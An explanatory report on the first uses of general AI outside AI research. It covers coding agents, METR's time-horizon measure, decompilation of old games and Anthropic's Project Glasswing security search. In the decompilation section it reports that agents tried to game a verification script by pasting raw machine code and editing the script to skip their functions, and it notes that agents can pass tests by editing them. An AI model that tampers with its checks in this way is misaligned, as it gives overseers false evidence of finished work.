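# The First Uses of Powerful General AI Outside AI Research

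## What the question asks and what counts as a first use

A general AI system is a single AI model that can do many kinds of tasks, such as drafting a letter, translating a contract, writing a computer program or explaining a tax form. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. Some uses of these systems spread within months of a new model's release while others take years, and economists, forecasters and AI companies disagree about what order to expect.

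Events at one company in the spring of 2026 show why the order of first uses is hard to describe. In April Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations so that they could search important software for security flaws. It kept the model from the public because, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. A model that its developer uses itself or gives only to chosen partners is a restricted model. Everyone else used weaker Claude models, and the June edition of Anthropic's Economic Index (2026), a series of reports on what people do with Claude, found many everyday uses. Requests for recipes ran at 2.3 times their average rate at 6 p.m., while email drafting and other business correspondence peaked slightly between 10 and 11 a.m.

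Which of these was the first use of powerful general AI depends on what one means by "use" and "first." The security engineers had the stronger system, but there were far more cooks and office workers. The two groups' systems also overlapped in what they could do, since the public models could find software flaws too, though not the most sophisticated ones.

### Tasks, jobs and who does the work

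The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review led by Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, distinguishes AI that can perform a variety of tasks from AI that specialises in one function. It classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of biological molecules, as general because scientists can adapt such models to neighbouring tasks, such as predicting where a small molecule will bind to a protein. That is reasonable for a review of risks, but for the question of which uses come first, protein-shape predictors belong with the specialised systems. AlphaFold 3 cannot draft a letter, so nobody has to choose between using it for biology and using it for office work, and its success in biology is not evidence of where people will first use a system that can do both.

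A task is one piece of work, such as drafting a contract. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does for pay: a lawyer drafts contracts, but also meets clients and argues in court. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, uses a similar definition from the International Labour Organization. The standard inventory for the United States is O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs and their tasks. Its entries can be very wide. One entry for computer research scientists, for example, is analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, objects that this covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's own list for AI research has over sixty tasks, some as narrow as watching a training run for faults. Width matters for dating first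 uses because the wider a task is, the sooner someone can point to a small part of it and claim that AI does the task.

Automation means the system does a task on instruction, while augmentation means a person and the system do it together. The choice of product can move the same task from augmentation towards automation. Anthropic found that when people had Claude write a blog post or article in its chat and office products, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions use the most capable models far more often, but Claude Code users still left more of the decisions to Claude when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model.

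Most work falls between augmentation and automation. Epoch AI rates each task in its list from 0 to 5. At 2, the system speeds up parts of the work while a person drives and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request and a person approves the result. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. Augmentation becomes automation around 3, though the exact point is a matter of judgement, as Epoch AI says of its ratings in general.

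An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, without an instruction for each one. For example, when a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

People thought in terms of tasks before any of these products existed. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) credits a 2003 paper by Autor, Levy and Murnane with shifting the study of automation from occupations to tasks. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) was an early application of this view to very advanced AI. Drexler asked what AI systems do, and answered that they provide services by performing tasks, with agents as one class of service among many. For example, a language translator could draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry and still do nothing except translate. Most earlier writing on superintelligence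 had pictured something like a single mind with its own goals. Drexler also distinguished developing AI from applying it, but treated development as a further set of tasks that AI would gradually take over.

Drexler expected a dedicated development process to produce stable products for specific purposes, but Mythos Preview is a general model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page attributes the model's skill at security to its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. If one release makes many tasks possible at once, the order in which developers finish separate products cannot determine the order of uses, and access, price and trust matter more.

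*AGI*, a short guide by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a more recent statement of the task view. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including difficult projects that last months. By this definition, AGI is a point on a scale of how much work AI can do, and first uses happen lower on that scale.

### Where AI research ends

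AI research is work whose purpose is to build better AI systems, including the coding and experiments involved. An engineer who asks a model to write the code for a training experiment is doing AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses nearly the same definition and excludes drug discovery and materials science. According to the workshop report, frontier companies were already using their best models to build better ones, often before releasing them to anybody else. Their staff knew the models' strengths and weaknesses and worked on the relevant tasks all day. A study of first uses should therefore leave out AI research, which would otherwise take first place almost by default and obscure the more open question of where these systems are used next.

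Whether a use counts as AI research depends on its purpose. If a general AI system writes a program that removes duplicate records from a database, a bank that uses the program to clean up its customer list is using AI outside AI research. An AI developer that runs the same program on the training text for its next model is doing AI research, since cleaning data is a normal stage of building a model. Not everything an AI company does with a model is AI research, however, and having one draft the lease for its offices is office work. The same rule applies to hardware. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of chips only so far as it contributes to improving AI.

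The purpose of a model's work is harder to observe than its content. A usage record shows that a model wrote a program but may not show what the program was for, so figures for software work are likely to include some AI research.

If a specialised chemistry model proposes a molecule that becomes a medicine, that is an important use of AI, but not of a general AI system. If a general system reads the literature, chooses the disease target and runs the chemistry model as one of its tools, its share of the work counts.

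### Four meanings of "first"

Even with the terms defined, "first" is ambiguous. It may mean first possible, the earliest date on which some system could do the task well enough to be useful. Economists use a related measure called exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. The date a use became possible is hard to determine. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on standard tests often overstate a system's practical usefulness because the tests leave out the complications of real work. They also call capabilities "jagged", meaning that leading systems do some hard things well and fail at some easy ones, so how hard people find a task is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do it. Reasoning systems have made significant progress in mathematics and other formal fields, where a checker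 can verify each step. Such work has checkable output, meaning that somebody can quickly and easily test whether the result is correct, often by computer.

"First in regular use" is a separate sense, which concerns when people began to rely on AI routinely for the task. The evidence is records of what people do. Anthropic's economists call their measure of regular use "observed exposure", which is the share of a job's tasks for which Claude is already in working use, with automated use weighted more heavily.

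The word may also refer to money, and mean the first use on which people spend more than on any other. Finally, it may refer to social change, where the bar can be very high. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. METR's survey of definitions of AGI includes a similar range. Some definitions concern what a system can do, others concern an economic result such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output, and transformative AI concerns the effect on society.

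For the Claude models of spring 2026, the leading use depends on whether we count what had newly become possible or what people regularly did. Security work led in new capabilities, where Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multistep cyberattacks that Britain's AI Security Institute uses as tests. In regular use, explanations were the most common product of conversations in Claude's chat and office products, at 17%, followed by documents and reports at 15%.

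Measured by money, the first use is probably a third task, building apps. Anthropic's report gives the number of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, which tracks the computing capacity each conversation uses. In conversations about work, a typical explanation takes about a fifth of the tokens of the median conversation, and building an app takes more than three times the median. One app therefore uses about as many tokens as fifteen explanations, so app building would need only a little over 1% of conversations to match all the explanations together. This estimate is rough because it treats typical conversations as averages and applies figures for work to personal use as well. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

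None of the three tasks had changed society on Karnofsky's scale. AI can be very capable and still have little effect if there is a bottleneck, a slow step that limits the whole process even when the other steps are fast. The partners in Anthropic's security programme soon found flaws faster than people could verify and patch them, and an unpatched flaw leaves the software as unsafe as before.

Karnofsky asked the social version of the question in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), namely what the first transformative application of AI would be. His candidates included chemical modelling, persuasion, and law enforcement and the military, any of which might change the world before highly general AI existed. Some of these could come from specialised systems, and those would answer Karnofsky's question but not the one about general AI.

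### Three expectations about the order

According to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and, in a milder form, Sam Altman of OpenAI put science first and see faster research as AI's great contribution. Epoch AI itself expects AI to take over a large share of common jobs before it can fully replace researchers. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) leans towards information and decision-making, where AI could change how people make sense of the world before anything like a superintelligent agent appears.

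These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because "first" means something different in each. Epoch AI is arguing mostly about money and whole jobs. Forethought is concerned with social change, and is more confident that the order matters than that it has the order right. If a chatbot changed how millions of people weigh a medical decision but earned very little, it might support Forethought's view without contradicting Epoch AI's claim about economic value. Epoch AI and the science-first view disagree more narrowly, about whether research is easier to automate than ordinary work and whether research is worth more.

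The order has practical consequences. Workers whose jobs lose tasks one by one over years have time to retrain, and Epoch AI advises people to plan for that rather than for a sudden end to human labour. Epoch AI also expects waves of displacement to transform public opinion on AI well before the technology produces explosive growth, so government policies that assume today's politics may not last. Forethought adds that early changes can affect who holds power and what tools people have when later changes arrive. For firms deciding what to build, Epoch AI bets that AI companies will earn more from software that handles routine office work than from a model that reasons like a Nobel laureate. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists the dynamics of the transition among nine grand challenges for economists, alongside growth and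 the distribution of income.

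## Writing software

Programming was the first kind of work for which businesses bought general AI on a large scale. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, and nine months later put the product's sales at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion, out of about $14 billion for the whole company. Programmers were also paying for rival agents such as OpenAI's Codex.

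Usage records support this. In a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, Anthropic matched 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, its public website, to the tasks of computer and mathematical jobs, mostly coding. In a survey Anthropic began in April, roughly 30% of about 9,700 respondents held such jobs, which is close to those jobs' share of Claude usage. Only 4% of American employees hold them.

The 35% figure leaves out much of the coding that people do with Claude, because programmers have been leaving the website. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% on the API, which other software uses to send requests to the model. Claude Code had become a large part of the API traffic. It splits one piece of work into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each request as a separate task, so the shares from the two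 channels can't be combined into a single figure.

A bigger gap is that all these people are Anthropic's customers, and programmers favour Anthropic. OpenAI's study of consumer ChatGPT accounts found that only about 4% of messages in mid-2025 concerned programming. ChatGPT had far more users, so the typical early user of a general AI system was probably not a programmer. The Anthropic figures, which probably include some AI research, support the narrower claim that programmers were early to use these systems for paid work and made up a far larger share of those users than of the workforce.

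### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text. To turn one into an agent, developers wrap it in an ordinary program, often called a harness, that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses.

Suppose a company's billing program puts the wrong due date on invoices issued on 31 January, and a programmer asks an agent to fix it. The harness sends the request to the model with a list of permitted commands, such as searching, opening or changing files, or running a program. The model replies with a search for "due date". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back. The model opens the right file and finds that the code adds one to the month, which turns 31 January into 31 February. It rewrites the code to use the last day of the next month when that month is too short to include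 the original date.

Then it runs the tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of code on an input with a known answer and checks whether the code's answer matches. The January test now passes, but an older test for December fails because the code has produced a thirteenth month. The error message gives the line, the expected date and the date the code returned. The harness passes this message to the model, which corrects the line and runs the tests again. When they all pass, the agent stops and shows the programmer what it changed.

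This loop works less well on long jobs, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the record of the work grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and details get lost. Agents also drift from their instructions. The developer Maurice Heumann had his harness summarise when the record reached 42% of the limit instead of the usual 90%, and made his agents reread their instructions every hour.

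Tests make this kind of work safe enough to delegate because they stop errors from piling up. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 95% of the time, then with no checks the whole job comes out right only 36% of the time (0.95^20). If a test catches every mistake and the model gets one more try at each failed step, with the same odds, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job 95% of the time. The true gain is smaller, because real tests miss some mistakes and a model that has misunderstood a problem often misunderstands it again. But the programmer does not have to watch, so a failed attempt uses computing time rather than their attention.

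Long before AI, programmers wrote tests to catch changes by others that broke their code, so a way to check agents' work already existed. But a test covers only what its writer thought of, and an agent can pass it in ways nobody intended, for instance by editing the test.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of progress on this kind of work is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The usual form of the curve is

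P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half. A horizon of four hours therefore means that the agent completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. The agent itself may need much less time, or more.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Going from 1 hour to 27 takes a little under five doublings, or about one every four months. This rate is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. METR estimates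 that the recent pace is faster, with a doubling about every 3.6 months.

The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. A wide range is expected when few tasks are long enough for the model to fail, because there is then little data to show where its success rate drops to half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already added longer tasks in January 2026, but still found few that the latest models could not do. The revision also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, so part of the apparent acceleration came from a change in how it was measured.

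The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of a 50% success rate. At 80%, the horizon is h divided by 4^(1/k). A 27-hour horizon would shrink to just under 7 hours if k were 1, and to under 3 hours if k were 0.6. These values of k are illustrations, not METR's estimates for the newest models. A 50% success rate would be far too low for work that nobody can check, but if the work comes with good tests, the customer knows which jobs failed and can run them again or give them to a person.

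Critics have attacked the measure for leaving out most of what makes real work hard. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer scores every task, that agents never have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and that few tasks penalize mistakes. METR listed these limits itself. Witkin also objects that the scale is based on the times of a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses newer data that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would have predicted. Naam's comparison covers research tasks at AI companies, which may well be messier than the repairs and new features that take up most programmers' time.

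The bias towards automatically scored tasks matters less for the question of first uses, because one would expect agents to be useful on those tasks first. This is difficult to confirm from METR's data. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for simple properties of tasks that would explain where agents do best, starting from the idea that they excel at software work that is easy to verify. It found little or no support for this idea, a result its author attributed mostly to the data and the method. If a computer can score every task in the set, there are no uncheckable tasks for comparison.

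### Whether programmers get faster

A model that can finish long tasks does not automatically make its user more productive. In an early, careful experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and improve. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and after finishing they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

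The result is specific to its time. The participants mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models with time horizons of an hour or less, on code they already knew better than almost anybody. Reading and correcting the model's suggestions took them longer than typing the code themselves would have. The gap between their perceived and measured speed has held up better than the slowdown, and it is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate their own gains.

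METR then ran a larger trial with newer tools, described in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. A more telling problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand. AI presumably helped most with those tasks, so the trial probably understated the gain. METR therefore began changing the trial's design.

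Earlier trials inside companies had more favourable results. Cui, Demirer and colleagues gave randomly chosen developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company an assistant that suggests the next lines of code. Across nearly 4,900 developers, those with the assistant completed about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained most. METR timed experts on single tasks in code they knew very well, while the company trials counted the changes that ordinary employees finished. The company trials are therefore a better guide for a firm with many junior programmers, although the tool in them was much weaker than an agent.

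None of these experiments tested the agents of late 2026, and a randomised trial of those agents would be hard to run if programmers refuse to join the group that works without them. Such refusals are some evidence that the agents help, since people do not usually turn down paid work to keep a tool that slows them down, though METR's first participants show that programmers can misjudge this.

### Rebuilding the code of old games

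Hobbyists who reconstruct video games provide the clearest example of how a perfect check helps an agent. Programmers write a game's source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into machine code, the bytes that the computer runs. Customers get only the machine code, which lacks most of the source code's names, comments and structure. Decompilation means writing source code that would produce the same program. The strictest form, matching decompilation, requires source code that the original compiler turns into the original machine code, byte for byte.

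Matching decompilation, which means writing source code that compiles to exactly the same machine code as an existing program, used to take volunteers years. It is easy to automate in one respect, because a computer can compare two files exactly with little computation. GambiConf's *Can LLMs Really Do Matching Decompilation?* describes an automated process. One program collects the definitions that a function (a small named unit of code) depends on, and another makes a rough first translation of the function's machine code into C. Claude improves the draft, the compiler turns it back into machine code, and a comparison tool marks every instruction that differs. Claude uses the differences to write another version, while another tool randomly rearranges the code to find a closer match. About three-quarters of the 60 functions tested matched.

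Decompilation progressed quickly once models could keep working in a loop. In *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games*, Lewis described agents as patient and good at spotting patterns but weak at simple arithmetic, and thought that relying on them alone would not get anyone far. Lewis then switched to Claude Opus 4.5 and a new process. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the share of matching code in Lewis's project had risen from 20% to 25% in about ten weeks, and it reached 45% about two weeks later. By September 2026, an AI model had filled the last gaps in the source code of Super Smash Bros. Melee, a 2001 fighting game that volunteers had been working on since July 2020. According to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код культового файтинга Super Smash Bros. Melee полностью декомпилировали*, one developer said that the model, GPT-6 Astra, solved in a day problems that had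 taken people months.

Heumann's project is the most instructive because it ran both with and without the check. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* describes how he set out to rebuild Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, a 2009 shooting game, with three working agents and a fourth that reviewed their code. For the first month the agents wrote code that was pleasant to read but used the wrong data types, invented some logic and dropped other logic. The reviewing agent let these errors through because it had no objective standard to apply and was swayed by the workers' comments justifying their changes. Trying to rescue that month's code took longer than starting again would have.

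Heumann then found the compiler that the original studio had used and wrote a script that passes or fails each rebuilt function by comparing it with the original bytes. Memory addresses differ between the two versions for harmless reasons, so the script skips them and checks instead that each reference leads to the right place. The agents promptly tried to get around the script. Some pasted in raw machine instructions where C code should have been, and some tried to edit the script so that it would skip their functions. Heumann banned the raw instructions and had the system check that the script had not changed.

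With the check in place, smaller and cheaper models whose work had been extremely bad became usable, because they could use the differences to see what to fix. Heumann could then run up to 17 agents at once. After almost two more months, 99% of the game's functions were present and 83% matched exactly. He believes that most of the rest also behave correctly, and says that the game runs flawlessly. He estimates that the project used 600 to 700 billion tokens, which cost about €1,200 on flat-rate subscriptions and would have cost $200,000 to $250,000 at AI companies' per-token prices. The subscription price is therefore a poor guide to the computing cost of such a project.

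Later projects went faster. Agents running Claude Fable 5.1 rebuilt a test version of Resident Evil 4, more than 523,000 lines of code, in under seven days, according to PlayGround.ru's *Исходный код Resident Evil 4 для GameCube полностью декомпилировали с помощью нейросетей*. A surviving file of original function names helped them. They also needed 782 special markers to make the compiler produce the right bytes, so the code may differ from what the studio wrote even though the compiled program matches.

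That difference helped break up the hobby. The site decomp.dev, which had ranked projects by the share of code that matched, announced in October 2026 that it would close its public index. Its founder accepted that AI speeds up the work considerably when people guide and review it. But Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard* describes people copying unfinished projects, letting AI push the percentage to the top and rushing out poor versions to play on a PC. The volunteers had wanted to understand how the games worked, and the score reflected that only while people had to understand the code to raise it.

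Most software has no original to match. In October 2026 a team used Claude to write free imitations of Adobe's programs, and Engadget's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* found the Photoshop substitute close enough to the original to use immediately. But users reported that it deleted images and merged layers at random, and it could not open Photoshop's own files. The developers could compare its menus with Photoshop's by eye, but they had no byte-for-byte standard for the rest of the program. Most commercial programming is similar, and developers have only the tests their company has managed to write. Heumann thinks other projects can get close to an exact check with enough creativity, which is plausible for a payroll system but harder to imagine for a photo editor.

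### Did AI companies simply build for themselves?

Programming may have come first because the people who build AI are programmers. They understand the work, they notice when a model does it badly, and better coding tools speed up their own research. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast based on METR's data, says that the AI laboratories focus disproportionately on coding. Even decompilation fits this account. In early 2026, the founder of decomp.dev noticed that new models could draw on information about the community's tools that nobody had given them in the conversation, and concluded that developers were training them on it. METR has suggested that agents may do well on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, either because the tasks come with precise, checkable specifications or because the companies already train on similar ones. People outside the companies cannot easily tell which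 explanation is right.

Customer spending is the best evidence of demand for AI coding tools outside the AI industry. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that businesses spent about $4 billion on these tools in 2025, more than half of the $7.3 billion they spent on AI products for a particular department, such as marketing or customer support. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, so it is not a neutral source. General-purpose assistants, which staff use for many tasks, brought in about twice as much as coding tools, so coding led among specific uses but not in the whole market. Still, most of the buyers were ordinary companies with no reason to favor AI engineers.

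Individual subscribers are also more willing to use up their allowance on programming. Anthropic found that paying Claude.ai users chose Opus, its most capable and most expensive class of model, for 55% of computer and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational tasks. Opus uses up a subscriber's allowance faster than other models do. The difference is modest, though, and Anthropic notes that cheaper models may already handle most schoolwork well.

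These figures show that the demand is real, but customers can choose only among the products on offer. The spending data cannot rule out that accounting might also have sold well if the laboratories had put the same effort into it in 2023. The games are better evidence that something besides the companies' priorities mattered, because Heumann's cheaper models failed before he added the check and succeeded after it.

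## Finding flaws in software and ciphers

An agent that can repair a billing program can also search it for security flaws, which are mistakes that an attacker might use to read private data, crash a machine or take control of it. The search for such flaws, through a programme called Project Glasswing, was the first outside use of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic kept from the public in April 2026. Anthropic chose this use itself, whereas customers largely decided which uses of coding agents came first.

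### Why Anthropic started with security

The main reason was that Mythos Preview was dangerous. A less dangerous model would have gone on general release, and nobody would have had to choose a first use for it. By the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being unusually secure. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. An attacker with the same model could have found the same flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, so defenders had limited time to find and fix the worst flaws first.

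Anthropic named eleven partners at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software joined them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free credits for using the model, so the early demand is weak evidence of what these organisations would have spent on their own. Once the credits ran out, the price was to be $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written.

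Access then widened. About 150 more organisations joined in June, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the successor model was available in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

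Security work also suits a general model because other people can reproduce its findings. Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had tried older models such as GPT-4 on their code and found that too many of the reported bugs were false. A false report takes almost no effort to produce but a lot of an engineer's time to refute. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the improvement since then to better models and a better harness. The harness gives each agent one file to search and has it support any suspected bug with a test case, a small input that triggers the bug when the browser runs it. If the browser behaves normally, the harness can dismiss the suspicion. The agent works in the same loop as a coding agent, except that it looks for an input that makes the program fail.

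A test case shows that a bug exists, but not that it is a security flaw worth fixing. The bug may be in code that no outsider can reach, somebody may have already reported it, or other defences may make it harmless. Mozilla rates a bug as serious based on how the browser fails, and usually does not check whether an attacker could use it. Much of the later argument about Project Glasswing is about the difference between a real bug and a serious flaw.

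### From suspicion to repair

Project Glasswing produced two sets of findings. The partners searched their own software and in the first month found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Separately, Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by a few volunteers, and published figures for each stage of that search on 22 May.

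Claude had reported 23,019 suspected flaws, none yet checked by a person, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, with Anthropic handling a few itself, then began reproducing these serious candidates and judging their severity. Of the 1,752 they had finished reviewing, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical. Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 and estimated that the search had already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed candidates are as likely to be serious as the reviewed ones.

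Far fewer flaws had been reported or fixed. Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about 530 high or critical flaws, and they had fixed 75. Another 827 confirmed flaws still had to be written up and reported. Fixing a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the low number of patches. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so the count misses some repairs. Volunteers were already overloaded, partly by many poor AI-generated bug reports from other people. The count was also early, because the industry customarily gives maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw.

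That last reason no longer applied by the autumn. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities by 22 May (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), so the 90 days for all of them ended in August at the latest. On 2 November, the same public dashboard showed a total of 629 known patches, including patches for flaws reported after May (Anthropic, 2026). At least 60% of the flaws reported by 22 May therefore had no known patch more than five months later. Some of those reports were probably false alarms or duplicates that needed no patch, but it's hard to believe that most were.

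Companies that fixed their own code moved much faster. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its engineers considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in one version of its browser, Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* compares this with the 22 fixes in Firefox 148 that came from a search by an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6. The better model does not account for the whole difference, because the browser versions differ and Mozilla had improved its harness in between.

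In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Members of the public reported 41 of them, and Mozilla's staff found the rest with various models and older tools. Mozilla handled the flood of bugs better than other projects did, but it did so by putting far more people on the work. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla describes long working days.

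This also works with public models. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, customers used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. Over a longer period and with a stronger model, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference to businesses repairing their own programs, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a slow exchange of confidential reports.

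### The dispute over 217 fixes

Seven months after the launch, the security company VulnCheck published a much less flattering account. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counts 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed, and calls the result a staggering failure. VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are using, and Anthropic sells a scanner for finding flaws.

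The figure of 217 flaws fixed by maintainers does not conflict with Mozilla alone having fixed 271 in one release, because the two figures count different things. The same is true of several other figures in this dispute.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 37,966 | Candidates from Anthropic's search of open-source projects, before any human check |
| 5,087 | Findings from that search that Anthropic had reported to maintainers |
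| 629 | Reported findings for which Anthropic knew of a patch |
| 217 | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings |
| 442 | Records in the public catalogue of flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic |
| 271 | Flaws that Mozilla found in its own browser with Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 |

The first four figures cover flaws that Anthropic looked for and reported to others. Mozilla ran the model on its own code, found the 271 flaws and repaired them without needing a report. Anthropic counts partners' findings like these separately, so the ledger's 217 does not include them. The ledger also can't show how much the partners have fixed.

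The ledger's count of 217 fixes is too low even for the open-source search, since Anthropic's dashboard gave 629 patches on the same day. Garrity (2026) had found a similar gap earlier, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 fixes in the ledger. Anthropic has not explained the difference. A likely reason is that the ledger marks a flaw as fixed only once its details are public, and so lags behind the repairs. Garrity could count the separate projects behind the 202 fixes, which supports this explanation because Anthropic names a project only when the period of secrecy ends. The ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, while the dashboard gained 208 patches.

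The 37,966 is also a poor base for a success rate because it includes every crash or suspicion that a Claude model produced. The outside firms had reviewed only about one in six, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to maintainers. The 629 patches are about 12% of those reported findings. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports, so they were at least reading most of them.

Garrity's objections to the quality of the findings are stronger. Anthropic reported that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, up from about 91% in May. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates and flaws that the maintainers do not intend to fix as real. The rate therefore measures how often the model points to a real fault, not how often its report is new or useful. The ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates in November, almost none of which it had listed in September. Anthropic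 lowered three of its totals after finding them.

Claude also rates its findings too severely. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have reasons to play flaws down, but in May the independent firms had also lowered the severity of many findings that Claude had rated as serious.

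Reports that skip the outside firms are a further problem. Of the 5,087, Anthropic had sent 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for this. In October it launched a scanner that open-source projects can choose to use, which Garrity says leaves the maintainers to do the checking. The record of curl, a common tool for transferring data, supports this. Its maintainers had published their response to 34 such reports. They decided that 19 were not security flaws, accepted six as minor flaws and had not yet judged nine. Curl is only one project and has been examined closely, so a larger share of the reports to other projects may be valid.

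Garrity makes two more comparisons, with the public catalogue of flaws and with known attacks. Most disclosed flaws get a numbered entry in this catalogue, called a CVE record. The catalogue gained 93,450 records in 2026 by early November, about 300 a day, and Garrity's 442 are about 0.5% of these. Those 442 leave out most of the partners' work, however, because Mozilla groups the flaws its own staff find into shared records. Three records cover 316 bugs in Firefox 150, so the 271 from Mythos Preview could add at most three to Garrity's count.

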